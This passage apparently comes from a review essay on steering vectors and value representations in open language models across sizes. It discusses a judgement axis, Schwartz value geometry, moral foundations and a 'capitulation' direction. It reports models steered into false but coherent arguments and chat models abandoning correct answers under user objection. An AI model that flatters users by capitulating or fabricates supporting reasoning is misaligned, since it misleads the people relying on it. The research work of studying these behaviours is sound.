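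The written reasoning usually changed along with the answer. Another model graded the reasoning, and its grades agreed well with those of two human experts. The typical failure was what Lu and colleagues call a coherent hallucination, a false argument that supports the answer. For example, when steered towards "right", Qwen 2.5 32B wrote that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet and concluded that "ice" comes before "house". On the TruthfulQA questions, steering at full strength towards the wrong answer raised the odds of such an argument, relative to sound reasoning, about 19-fold. Reasoning before answering did not weaken the effect of steering. In the alphabet task, the slope was 6.77 when the reasoning came before the answer and 4.60 when it came after.

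In the last task, the model wrote critical evaluations of 30 debatable statements. Steering moved both the argument and the conclusion towards support or opposition. At full strength, 20 of the 30 arguments were sound when steered towards opposition, but only 11 when steered towards support. This gap may have little to do with the axis, because eight of the statements were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience ("The flat-earth theory is correct"), which no one can soundly support.

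### The same tests in eight models

The other models were Qwen 2.5 at 3B, 7B, 32B and 72B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Lu and colleagues built a new axis for each one from its own activations. They report that the axes from the two answer formats correlated above 0.706 in every model, though the supplement lists 0.703 for Gemma. These correlations compare axes within a single model, so they show that each model has a stable axis but not that different models share one.

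The chosen layers lay between 42% and 74% of the way through the network. Family appears to matter more than size, since all five Qwen models fall between 60% and 74% and the other three between 42% and 54%. Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.967 between the chosen layer's number and the total number of layers. A high correlation is nearly guaranteed when the models have from 28 to 80 layers and the chosen layer is always somewhere near the middle.

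Steering had a significant effect on value statements and headlines in all eight models. The supplement gives the slopes for each model, and the table shows them for the Qwen family.

| Qwen 2.5 | Value statements, rated 0–9 | Headlines, two choices | Headlines, rated 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.552 | 0.755 | 0.765 |
| 7B | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.821 |
| 14B | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.839 |
| 32B | 0.855 | 0.712 | 0.913 |
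| 72B | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.834 |

The slopes on the two-choice headlines barely change with model size. The difference between the 72B and 3B models is −0.013, with a 90% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.03 if the two estimates are independent, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1. The slope for value statements is less stable, rising by more than half between 3B and 32B and then dropping. It differs even more between models of similar size, from 0.533 in Mistral 7B to 0.911 in Llama 3.1 8B.

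The effect on reasoning also appeared in all eight models. A push towards the wrong answer made coherent hallucinations more likely on the TruthfulQA questions, and Lu and colleagues report that this effect did not shrink in larger models. The alphabet task provides less evidence about size because Lu and colleagues excluded models that scored below 80% without steering, which left only the four Qwen models from 7B upwards.

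### How much of the stability comes from the method

Lu and colleagues chose each model's range of doses as the range in which support for the value statements moves steadily. That choice guaranteed part of this result, the positive slope on those statements, so finding it in all eight models is not a discovery about them.

The rescaling causes a separate problem, because a dose of 1 means the end of each model's own range. Suppose that average support in a small model rises from 10% to 90% as the raw coefficient goes from −10 to 10, and that in a large model it rises from 40% to 60% as the coefficient goes from −40 to 40. Support changes by 4 percentage points per unit in the small model and 0.25 in the large one, a sixteenfold difference. If all statements respond alike and in a straight line, both models have a standardised slope of exactly 1. Equal standardised slopes are therefore compatible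 with a large loss of both potency and efficacy. Ruling that out would require the raw ranges, the relative doses and the changes in percentage points.

This matters most for the claim about reasoning. If a model resists steering, its value judgements may keep moving steadily up to a higher coefficient, and the procedure then gives it a stronger push. This could hide any resistance to false arguments that a larger model gains from its greater knowledge. The larger models also had more sound reasoning to lose, since accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions without steering was 60% in the 3B model and 93% in the 72B model. The finding that the effect "did not shrink" therefore shows that it was still present at 72B, but not that a 72B model is as easy to mislead as a 3B one.

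The transfer to other tasks is much better evidence. The choice of range did not guarantee an effect on the headlines, the word pairs or the factual questions, yet there was one in every model that Lu and colleagues tested on them. A simple response habit, such as preferring the first option, doesn't explain the transfer well. It could account for the results in the two-choice formats, where the options for support (A) and positive sentiment (M) always came first, but the rating scales put the positive end last, and the order varied in the word pairs.

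Within each model, the doses are the same for every task, so dividing the effect on headlines by the effect on value statements would cancel the unknown dose. Comparing this ratio across models would test whether the axis transfers equally well at every size. The standardised slopes can't be used for this, because each is scaled by the spread of responses in its own task.

The causal profile is also missing two entries. Lu and colleagues added the axis but didn't remove it, so it is unclear whether any of the models depends on it to make judgements. They used neutral words to control for specificity, which shows that the axis affects some choices and not others, but not how a random direction of equal length would affect the same judgements.

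*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) includes that control for a related claim. It studies trade-offs between pairs of values and builds a steering direction for each pair from the directions for the other pairs. These directions shifted the model's judged priorities by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones. So a component shared across value questions can produce most of the effect of a pair-specific one, and the shift isn't just a result of perturbing the model.

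### What the axis tracks at each size

The clearest change with size is in what determines a statement's position on the judgement axis. Lu and colleagues asked each model whether 100 statements about the order of two letters were right or wrong. They then tested how well positions along the axis separated the statements the model called right from those it called wrong, and how well they separated the true statements from the false ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The last column compares the judgement axis with a "truth axis", the first principal component of the activations on the letter statements.

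| Qwen 2.5 | Answers correct | Separation by own answers | Separation by truth | Correlation between the two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 | 0.804 |
| 7B | 71% | 0.986 | 0.916 | 0.660 |
| 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.640 |
| 32B | 90% | 0.978 | 0.961 | 0.526 |
| 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 | 0.606 |

In the 3B model, the axis matches the answer the model is about to give much better than it matches the truth. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the axis mainly reflects the model's own confidence rather than external correctness, which fits the 3B model. In the 72B model, the axis matches the truth better than it matches the model's answer, and it separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly even though the model gets 22% of them wrong.

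Better answers in the larger models don't fully explain the change. The 7B model is barely more accurate than the 3B model, but its axis tracks the truth far better. (The paper's text describes these scores as positions on the judgement axis, while the table's heading refers to the truth axis. It makes little difference, because the two sets of positions correlate at 0.988 or more in every Qwen model.)

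A monitor that used this axis to measure truth would therefore work well at 72B and poorly at 3B, even though steering along it affects judgements in both. A direction can change a model's judgements without measuring truth well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares many directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and finds that no direction is best for both probing and steering. In a Gemma model, the difference-in-means direction barely separated truthful from untruthful answers (a score of 0.596), but steering along it still changed the model's behaviour.

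The high correlations between positions also make the judgement axis and the truth axis look more alike than they are. In the 14B model, positions on the two axes correlate at 0.995, while the axes themselves correlate at only 0.640. This can happen when the letter statements vary much more along the truth axis than in other directions. If they spread ten times as far along the truth axis as at right angles to it, for example, positions along any direction with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to that axis will correlate with the truth positions at about 0.99.

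An overlap of 0.640 is still large for two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions would have an overlap close to zero. But the axes could easily have different effects. Across the eight models, the judgement axis correlates with the truth axis at 0.38 to 0.80, and with an axis for good and bad words at 0.33 to 0.68. Lu and colleagues accept that the axes are not identical and argue that they share a core.

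### Value or assent

Lu and colleagues call their direction the valence-assent axis. Valence is how good or bad something is, and assent is agreement that a claim is correct. The axis may not represent value at all. Almost every task asks for something like a yes or a no (support or oppose, right or wrong, positive or negative), and the activations come from the last token, where the model is about to answer. A direction that encoded only whether the coming answer is affirmative would therefore pass most of the tests.

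The word pairs are the best evidence against that reading, since they contain no claim to agree with. But the 80 pairs include "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose", which express assent or dissent. The reported slope pools them with moral pairs such as "honest" and "deceptive". A slope for the 20 moral pairs alone would be more informative. Testing statements in which valence and assent conflict would also help, such as "Torture is wrong", where agreeing means condemning something.

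The letter statements have a similar weakness because all of them are affirmative. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separates a general truth direction from one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. In an early layer, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. Lu and colleagues worked at middle depth or later, which is reassuring, but their test can't distinguish the two directions without negated statements. The confusion may be worse in small models, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general one become more consistent as models become more capable.

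A single axis also may not hold most of what a model represents about good and bad. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) builds a valence direction from nine emotional stories and finds it useful for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. When the experimenters removed that direction from the activations of Qwen 3 4B and retrained a probe on what was left, the probe's score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. Removing random directions caused a smaller drop, but the remaining activations still held almost all the information about sentiment.

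### When kinds of good run together

If a model represented every kind of evaluation on one axis, it should have trouble distinguishing different kinds of good. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set paired each action with an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at four price levels. The models rated the first set for morality and grammar, and the second for morality and the object's price.

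People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but many models' ratings of the two were correlated. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about funding clean water. Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but bad grammar did not lower the moral ratings. The effect remained when Cho and colleagues matched the sentences for how predictable they were to the model, so rare wording doesn't explain it.

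The table shows how strongly grammar and price ratings correlated with morality in four families, where zero would mean no confusion.

| Family | Grammar and morality, smaller → larger | Price and morality, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 72B) | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.73 → 0.57 |
| Qwen 3 (8B, 235B) | 0.20 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 (9B, 27B) | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.14 |

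Across all the models, the confusion had almost no correlation with parameter count (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). These pooled figures may hide trends within families, because the confusion about price falls with size in three of the four families above. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B distinguished the kinds of good, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.05, while Qwen 2.5 72B did not. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no confusion. GPT-5.4 Mini distinguished price from morality (−0.01), but the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did not (0.46).

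Four of the eight models that Lu and colleagues studied (Qwen 2.5 at 7B, 32B and 72B, and Gemma 2 9B) appear in these results, and all four confuse the kinds of good. The eight may therefore come from families where a shared axis is unusually prominent. Models that keep the kinds apart might still have overlapping internal representations of them, but nobody outside the companies can check this in the closed models.

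Inside the open models, the representations are more complicated than a single axis. Cho and colleagues built a difference-in-means vector for each kind of good and compared the sentences' positions along these vectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, moral and grammatical positions correlated at up to 0.75. Moral and economic positions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 in layer 17, one layer from where Lu and colleagues steered the same model. In layer 17, "morally good" and "expensive" therefore pointed in nearly opposite directions, although the model's ratings of the two rose together.

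To test whether the moral vector caused the confusion, Cho and colleagues used what they call double ablation:

h′ = h − 2(h·r)r

Subtracting the component along r twice, instead of once as in ordinary ablation, reverses its sign. In the toy model from the first section, this changes h = (5, 5) to (−3.4, −6.2), and the component along r goes from 7 to −7 instead of to 0. The intervention gives a virtuous act the sign of a wicked one along r, so it can't show that a judgement needs this direction. Cho and colleagues chose double subtraction because single ablation didn't give reliable results in their validation tests.

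Reversing the moral component in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. If the direction had carried the whole moral judgement, the correlation should have turned negative. Most of the judgement evidently reached the output by another route, or later layers restored it.

The same intervention also moved grammar ratings closer to people's and raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

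It is surprising that reversal helps, because reversing an unwanted influence should leave an equally unwanted one of the opposite sign. Perhaps only about half of the moral influence on grammar ratings runs along the vector. Reversing that half would then cancel the other half. Removing it would leave the other half in place, which would explain why single ablation was too weak.

The results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. The three models come from different families, so comparing them doesn't show how the moral vector's influence changes with size. Qwen 2.5 72B would be the natural next test because it confuses the same kinds of good as the 7B model and differs from it mainly in size.

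## Schwartz values: geometry that improves with size

A single axis of judgement can't distinguish tradition from independence, because a model may rate both as good. A model needs more directions to separate them, and Schwartz's theory of basic human values predicts how those directions should relate to one another.

### The circle

Schwartz places values on a circle with four broad regions: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Neighbouring values go together, so a person who cares about achievement tends to care about power too. Values on opposite sides, such as independent thought and tradition, conflict. A later version of the theory divides the original ten values into 19, and researchers who label values in text usually add objectivity as a twentieth.

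The theory makes predictions about pairs of values, so researchers can test it in models of any width by comparing cosine similarities within each model, with twenty vectors giving 190 pairs.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turned the circle into numbers. They spaced the 20 values evenly, so each step is 360/20 = 18 degrees:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × steps between the two values, going the shorter way round)

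If independent thought is number 1, achievement is number 5 and protecting nature is number 18. Achievement and protecting nature are 7 steps apart by the shorter route, so the angle between them is 7 × 18 = 126 degrees and their predicted similarity is cos 126°, or −0.59. Achievement and dominance are neighbours, so their predicted similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95. Achievement and being dependable are opposite each other, so their predicted similarity is −1. The even spacing is an idealisation. People's questionnaire answers fit the circle only approximately, so no model should be expected to fit it perfectly.

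Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one before comparing them. This removes whatever the vectors have in common. In most of their examples, a person wrote the value-laden answer and a language model wrote the neutral one, so the common part could include a difference in writing style. The subtraction would also remove a general judgement axis like the one Lu and colleagues found, if all 20 vectors contained it equally.

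Subtracting the average can give two vectors a negative similarity even when they point almost the same way inside the model. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

### Seven ways to build a value vector

The dataset has 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a particular value and an answer meant to be neutral. Nearly all come from a collection of arguments that annotators had labelled with values, and 911 come from psychological questionnaires. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid. In the others, the "neutral" answer usually still expressed the value or hardly differed from the answer it was paired with. The main experiments used 200 examples per value, or 4,000 in all.

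Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. Four of them, which they call distribution-driven, derive the vector from where the two kinds of answer lie in activation space:

- CAA takes the difference in means, as in the Llama 2 refusal experiments.
- SAS takes a similar difference after a sparse autoencoder has re-expressed each activation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary.
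- SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards the CAA direction without changing its length.
- ODESteer moves the activation in many small steps, following a classifier that separates the two kinds of answer.

The other three, which they call behaviour-centric, start from the output. OPT searches for a vector that makes the value-laden answer more probable and the other answer less probable. BiPO does something similar with a preference-based training objective. COLD-Steer estimates how one training step on the value-laden answers would shift the activations. To compare all seven, the researchers defined each method's value vector as the average shift it causes in the residual stream.

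The table shows results for the base versions of two models, before chat training. "Gain" is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer expressing the target value. "Fit" is the rank correlation between the 190 measured similarities and the predicted ones.

| Method | Gain, Qwen 3.5 9B | Fit, Qwen 3.5 9B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B | Fit, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
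| CAA | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| SAS | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| SphericalSteer | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| OPT | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |

In Qwen, SphericalSteer and OPT change the target answers by almost the same amount, but only SphericalSteer's vectors resemble the circle. This is probably because OPT accepts any vector that changes the answer, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the value. In Llama, three of the distribution-driven methods also steer much more strongly, so the similar success on the target holds mainly in Qwen.

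At the best fit, 0.51, the predicted order accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the measured one. Abootorabi and colleagues give it a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but their test wrongly treats the 190 pairs as independent, when each vector appears in 19 of them. A fairer test would shuffle the value labels many times and count how often a random arrangement fits as well.

### Fit to the circle as models grow

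The size comparison uses CAA on base models.

| Family | Fit, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B) | 0.25 → 0.34 → 0.41 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 0.13 → 0.30 → 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.24 → 0.31 → 0.33 |

The fit rises with each increase in model size in all three families. If size made no difference and every ordering were equally likely, this would happen once in 864 times, so the trend is probably real. The fit also rises with SphericalSteer in both Qwen families, but this isn't independent confirmation because SphericalSteer starts from the CAA direction. Raw activations, without a steering vector, fit the circle only weakly (0.16 to 0.22 in Qwen 3.5), and their fit doesn't improve steadily with size.

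The fit depends less on a model's size than on its family. Gemma 4 31B scores 0.38, below Qwen 3.5 4B, which has about an eighth as many parameters. Qwen 2.5 32B scores about the same as Qwen 3.5 2B. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the fit ranges from 0.20 in Falcon 7B to 0.46 in Qwen 3.5 9B, a difference as large as the whole rise within Qwen 3.5.

The trend also depends on the measure. Abootorabi and colleagues calculated a polarity score, which is the average similarity within families of related values minus the average similarity between opposing groups. The score falls from 0.30 to 0.27 between Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and by about the same amount between Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B.

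The precision of the scores is hard to judge. When the researchers rebuilt the CAA vectors from new examples, the fit changed by only 0.02 in Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the paper gives two scores for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in the size comparison and 0.50 in the method comparison. That gap is slightly larger than the rise in score from Qwen 3.5 2B to 9B.

Some of the fit may come from examples that express several values at once. If arguments about achievement often mention power too, the two vectors will be similar partly because they come from similar text. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single value label, the CAA fit in Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Only about half of that sample had a single label, so some overlap remained.

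The rise could also come from cleaner measurement. If a small and a large model arranged the 20 values identically but the small model's vectors contained more noise, the noise would distort some of the similarities and lower the small model's score. Building each vector twice from separate examples, at every model size, would show how much noise there is.

Chat training makes the fit much worse. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the CAA fit falls from 0.46 in the base model to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned model, slightly below the 0.8B base model. The SAS fit falls from 0.51 to 0.33. The size comparison covers only base models, so the geometry may not improve with size in chat models, which are the ones most people use.

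### What steering one value does to the others

If value vectors capture how values relate, steering towards achievement should also favour power and should do less for dependability, or even count against it. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this cross-value transfer by steering towards each value and scoring the model on the other 19:

1. Steer towards one value and record how much more or less often the model picks the answers that express each of the others. Repeating this for all 20 values gives 380 changes.
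2. Subtract the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each scored value. Some vectors are strong everywhere and some values are easy to move, and neither fact says anything about a particular pair.
3. Multiply what remains by the predicted similarity of the two values, and average over the 380 pairs.

Suppose steering towards achievement raises dominance by 12 points and dependability by 4, when the averages suggest a rise of 8 for each. The remainders are +4 and −4. They are multiplied by 0.95 and −1, so they contribute 3.8 and 4 to the score. Both contributions are positive, as the theory predicts, even though steering made the model favour dependability more often than before. Abootorabi and colleagues describe good vectors as suppressing opposing values, but this score can't distinguish suppression from a smaller-than-expected rise.

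They also grouped the pairs by distance around the circle and checked whether the average transfer fell as the distance grew. A score of 1 means it fell at every step. The distribution-driven methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. The behaviour-centric methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama, where they tended to help distant values more than near ones. Stronger steering doesn't fully explain the difference. In Llama, COLD-Steer raised the target value more than ODESteer did, yet its transfer tended to increase with distance.

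Two methods can therefore have similar effects on the target value but different effects on everything else. In the causal profile, this is a difference in reach, and a safety team that tested only the target would miss it.

Across the 14 combinations of method and model, fit to the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the transfer score, compared with 0.78 for gain on the target. With so few points, that advantage is too small to mean much. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between methods, so it can't show that transfer improves when a larger model fits the circle better.

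Abootorabi and colleagues ran the transfer test only on Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two models of nearly equal size from different families. Their comparison across sizes measures only geometry, and cosine similarity does not measure how strongly a vector acts. The study therefore shows that the representation becomes more orderly with size, but it does not show that its causal role persists. Running the transfer test on all four Qwen 3.5 models, with doses matched relative to the activations, would test this directly.

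### Values a model has and values it is told to have

A value vector's effect also depends on how researchers get the model to express the value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The intrinsic vector was the difference in means between ordinary answers that expressed the value and those that didn't. The prompted vector came from the same comparison after they had instructed the model to prioritise the value.

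The two kinds of vector overlap but aren't interchangeable. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the intrinsic vectors raised the target value by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point questionnaire, and the prompted ones by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that lay along the other. The intrinsic remainder raised scores by only 0.23, while the prompted remainder raised them by 1.31, more than half the original effect.

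The part that the prompted and intrinsic vectors share seems to carry most of the value's meaning. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared directions for the ten values, they formed roughly the circle that Schwartz predicts, but the directions that separate prompted from intrinsic expression did not. The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors were similar for all ten values, and steering along their average made the model better at following unrelated instructions, such as to use a particular gender in a translation. So a prompted value vector is partly an instruction-following vector. If larger models follow instructions better, its effect could grow with size for reasons unrelated to the value.

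Han and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether an answer expressed a value. The probes scored about 0.95 out of 1, but steering along a probe's direction had 29% to 39% less effect than steering along the difference in means. (They used the same coefficient for both, so a difference in vector length might explain some of this.)

They steered three sizes of Qwen 2.5 chat model, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the average rise on the English questionnaire.

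| Qwen 2.5 | Intrinsic vector | Prompted vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7B | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| 32B | 0.91 | 1.17 |

The effect of steering peaks at 7B and is about half as large at 32B, although the shared directions still form a circle in the 32B model. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the fit to the circle rose from 0.24 in the 7B base model to 0.33 in the 32B base model. These results are consistent with the idea that geometry can hold steady or improve while the effect of steering shrinks.

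Comparing the 1.5B and 7B results doesn't prove an improvement with size, because the doses may not be comparable. The 1.5B result uses a coefficient of 2 and the 7B result a coefficient of 4. At a coefficient of 4, the 1.5B model's intrinsic effect drops to 0.23 and its prompted effect becomes negative. Nearly all of the best layers in the 7B model also lie between layers 12 and 15, while those in the 1.5B model are scattered from layer 0 to layer 27.

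A ceiling effect, like the one Ali and colleagues suspected in Llama 2, could explain some of the decline at 32B. Across their models, Han and colleagues found that steering raised a value's score less when the score was already high, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the change is the steered score minus the starting score.

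### Moral foundations in 14 models

Moral foundations theory offers another predicted arrangement. It traces moral judgement to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each concern from about 200 short scenarios, using seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. To test the directions on ordinary language, they took Reddit posts that people had labelled and measured how far posts about each concern lay from non-moral posts along its direction.

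On this measure, larger models are not consistently better. Of the base models, Qwen 2.5 7B separates moral from non-moral posts most clearly, with an average gap of 0.59 standard deviations at its best layers. The 14B and 32B versions separate them less well, and in many of their middle layers the direction points the wrong way, so moral posts score below non-moral ones. In Llama 3.1, the separation hardly changes between 8B and 70B, though the share of layers where the direction points the wrong way falls from 33% to 25% in the base models.

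Over the same three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the fit to Schwartz's circle improves while the separation of moral posts gets worse. The results are compatible because the fit describes how 20 directions relate to each other, while the separation describes how well a single direction sorts real text. Anyone claiming that a model's value geometry "improves with size" therefore has to specify which property improves.

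The moral directions also don't closely follow their theory, which groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness lies closer to authority than to care. Only the two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B follow the prediction. Abootorabi and colleagues found the predicted grouping with distribution-driven vectors in Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but they used a newer version of the theory. That version splits fairness into equality and proportionality and puts them in different groups.

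Yu and colleagues also steered all 14 models, with doses set relative to the activation norm, and scored their answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers changed almost linearly with the dose. Some of that regularity comes from the method, because the researchers chose each layer by its dose-response curve.

Chat training affected steering differently across model families. In Llama 3.1 8B it raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42, so a push of 20% of the norm moved answers by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale instead of 0.08. In the Qwen models it cut the slope to between a half and a quarter. The separation of the Reddit posts mostly changed in the same direction, increasing for some concerns in Llama 3.1 8B and decreasing for all five in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is some evidence that geometry and causal effect change together when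 training changes, which makes it more worthwhile to run the missing test of whether they also change together across model sizes.

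## A direction for giving in to user pressure, from 0.5B to 14B

Few of the experiments so far removed a value representation at more than one model size. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did so in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They searched eight Qwen 2.5 and Llama chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for a direction that tracks whether a model is about to drop a correct answer because the user objects. They then removed the direction in three of the models. They conclude that a usable direction appears at around 7 billion parameters, and that the quality of the probe predicts whether removing the direction changes behaviour. Their evidence is much better for the first conclusion than for the second.

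The study is pre-registered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses, pass marks and order of work before collecting any data.

### Objecting to a correct answer

Each test is a short conversation:

1. The model answers one of 568 trivia questions.
2. The user objects in one of four ways: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, emotional distress or an appeal to what other people think. Each type has five wordings.
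3. The model answers again, and a second model judges which answer it finally commits to.

When the model's first answer is correct, the conversation counts as a flip if the second answer is wrong and as a hold if it is still correct. Aamir and Bin Adil separately count abandonments, in which the model withdraws its answer without giving another. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, plain doubt causes more flips than emotional appeals do, but the order reverses when abandonments count as flips.

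The judge also labelled many replies as abandonment when the model was doing something else. For example, when the user said that the model's friends disagreed, the model might reply that it had no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of the judge's abandonment verdicts, depending on the model.

One of the researchers graded 200 conversations independently and agreed with the judge on 81% of them. All 200 came from two of the smallest models, so the judge's error rate at 7B and above is unknown.

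### Comparing flips and holds within a question

A simple difference in means between flips and holds could pick up the difficulty of the question. Suppose each activation has two entries, where the first tracks how obscure the question is and the second tracks whether the model gives in. On an obscure question, the model flips three times with activation (8, 1) and holds once with (8, 0). On a familiar one, it flips once with (2, 1) and holds three times with (2, 0). The flips average (6.5, 1) and the holds average (3.5, 0), so the difference is (3, 1), which mostly reflects obscurity.

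Aamir and Bin Adil therefore take the difference within each question and average the results. In the example, both questions give (0, 1), which is the right direction. They can use only questions that produced at least one flip and one hold, which they call matched questions. They record the activations at the last token before the second answer begins.

### The gate

A direction has to pass a test, or gate, before the researchers treat it as usable. An earlier study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), shows why. In a pilot with 52 conversations, a direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B separated flips from holds with an AUROC of 0.81, but the AUROC was 0.53 on questions left out when fitting the direction. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model has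 1,536 dimensions, about 30 for each conversation, and with that many a direction can separate the examples used to fit it under almost any labelling.

The gate has two conditions. First, the direction must reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions it wasn't fitted on. The researchers leave out one question at a time, fit the direction on the others and score the conversations about the omitted question. Second, this AUROC must exceed the average AUROC from shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations. To get the shuffled results, the researchers shuffle the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times, repeating the whole procedure each time.

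They also ran a positive control, using the same procedure to find a direction that should exist, one that separates conversations with an objection from those without. It scored 1.000 in all eight models. Aamir and Bin Adil take this as proof that a failed gate means the direction is really absent, but the control is too easy to support that. A prompt with an objection is longer and worded differently, so almost any method would detect it. Planting a weak artificial signal of known strength would test whether the procedure can find a subtle direction.

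### Probe scores and behaviour by size

In the table, the recovery rate is how often an objection turns a wrong first answer into a right one.

| Model | Matched questions | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Flip rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
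| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 31.9% | 33.3% |

Only the three models at 7B and above pass the gate. Seven of the eight models beat their shuffled-label threshold, so most of the smaller ones do have a weak signal.

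The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores. A standard formula gives an error of roughly 0.03 for each score except the 0.5B model's, without accounting for the similarity of conversations about the same question. The jump from 0.617 to 0.778 in Qwen is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 0.655 to 0.710 in Llama and the drop from 7B to 14B in Qwen could easily be. With a pass mark of 0.65, the 3B Llama model would also pass, and with one of 0.75, only Qwen 2.5 7B would.

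Picking the best layer in each model doesn't explain Qwen's jump, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. Picking the best result is a bigger problem in the search through individual attention heads, which covers up to 1,920 heads per model. Aamir and Bin Adil compared each model's best head with the best scores any head in that model reached with shuffled labels. By this measure, the heads carried a clear signal mainly in the models that had already passed the gate. Even the best head in Qwen 2.5 7B failed a second threshold, carried over from the residual-stream test, because occasional extreme values in the shuffled scores for single heads pushed that threshold too high.

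Aamir and Bin Adil wrongly predicted that objections would do more harm than good at every size. The flip rate divided by the recovery rate falls steadily as the models grow, from 5.0 to 0.7 in Qwen and from 3.6 to 1.0 in Llama. Because this change in behaviour is gradual while Qwen's probe score jumps, they argue that the two changes are separate.

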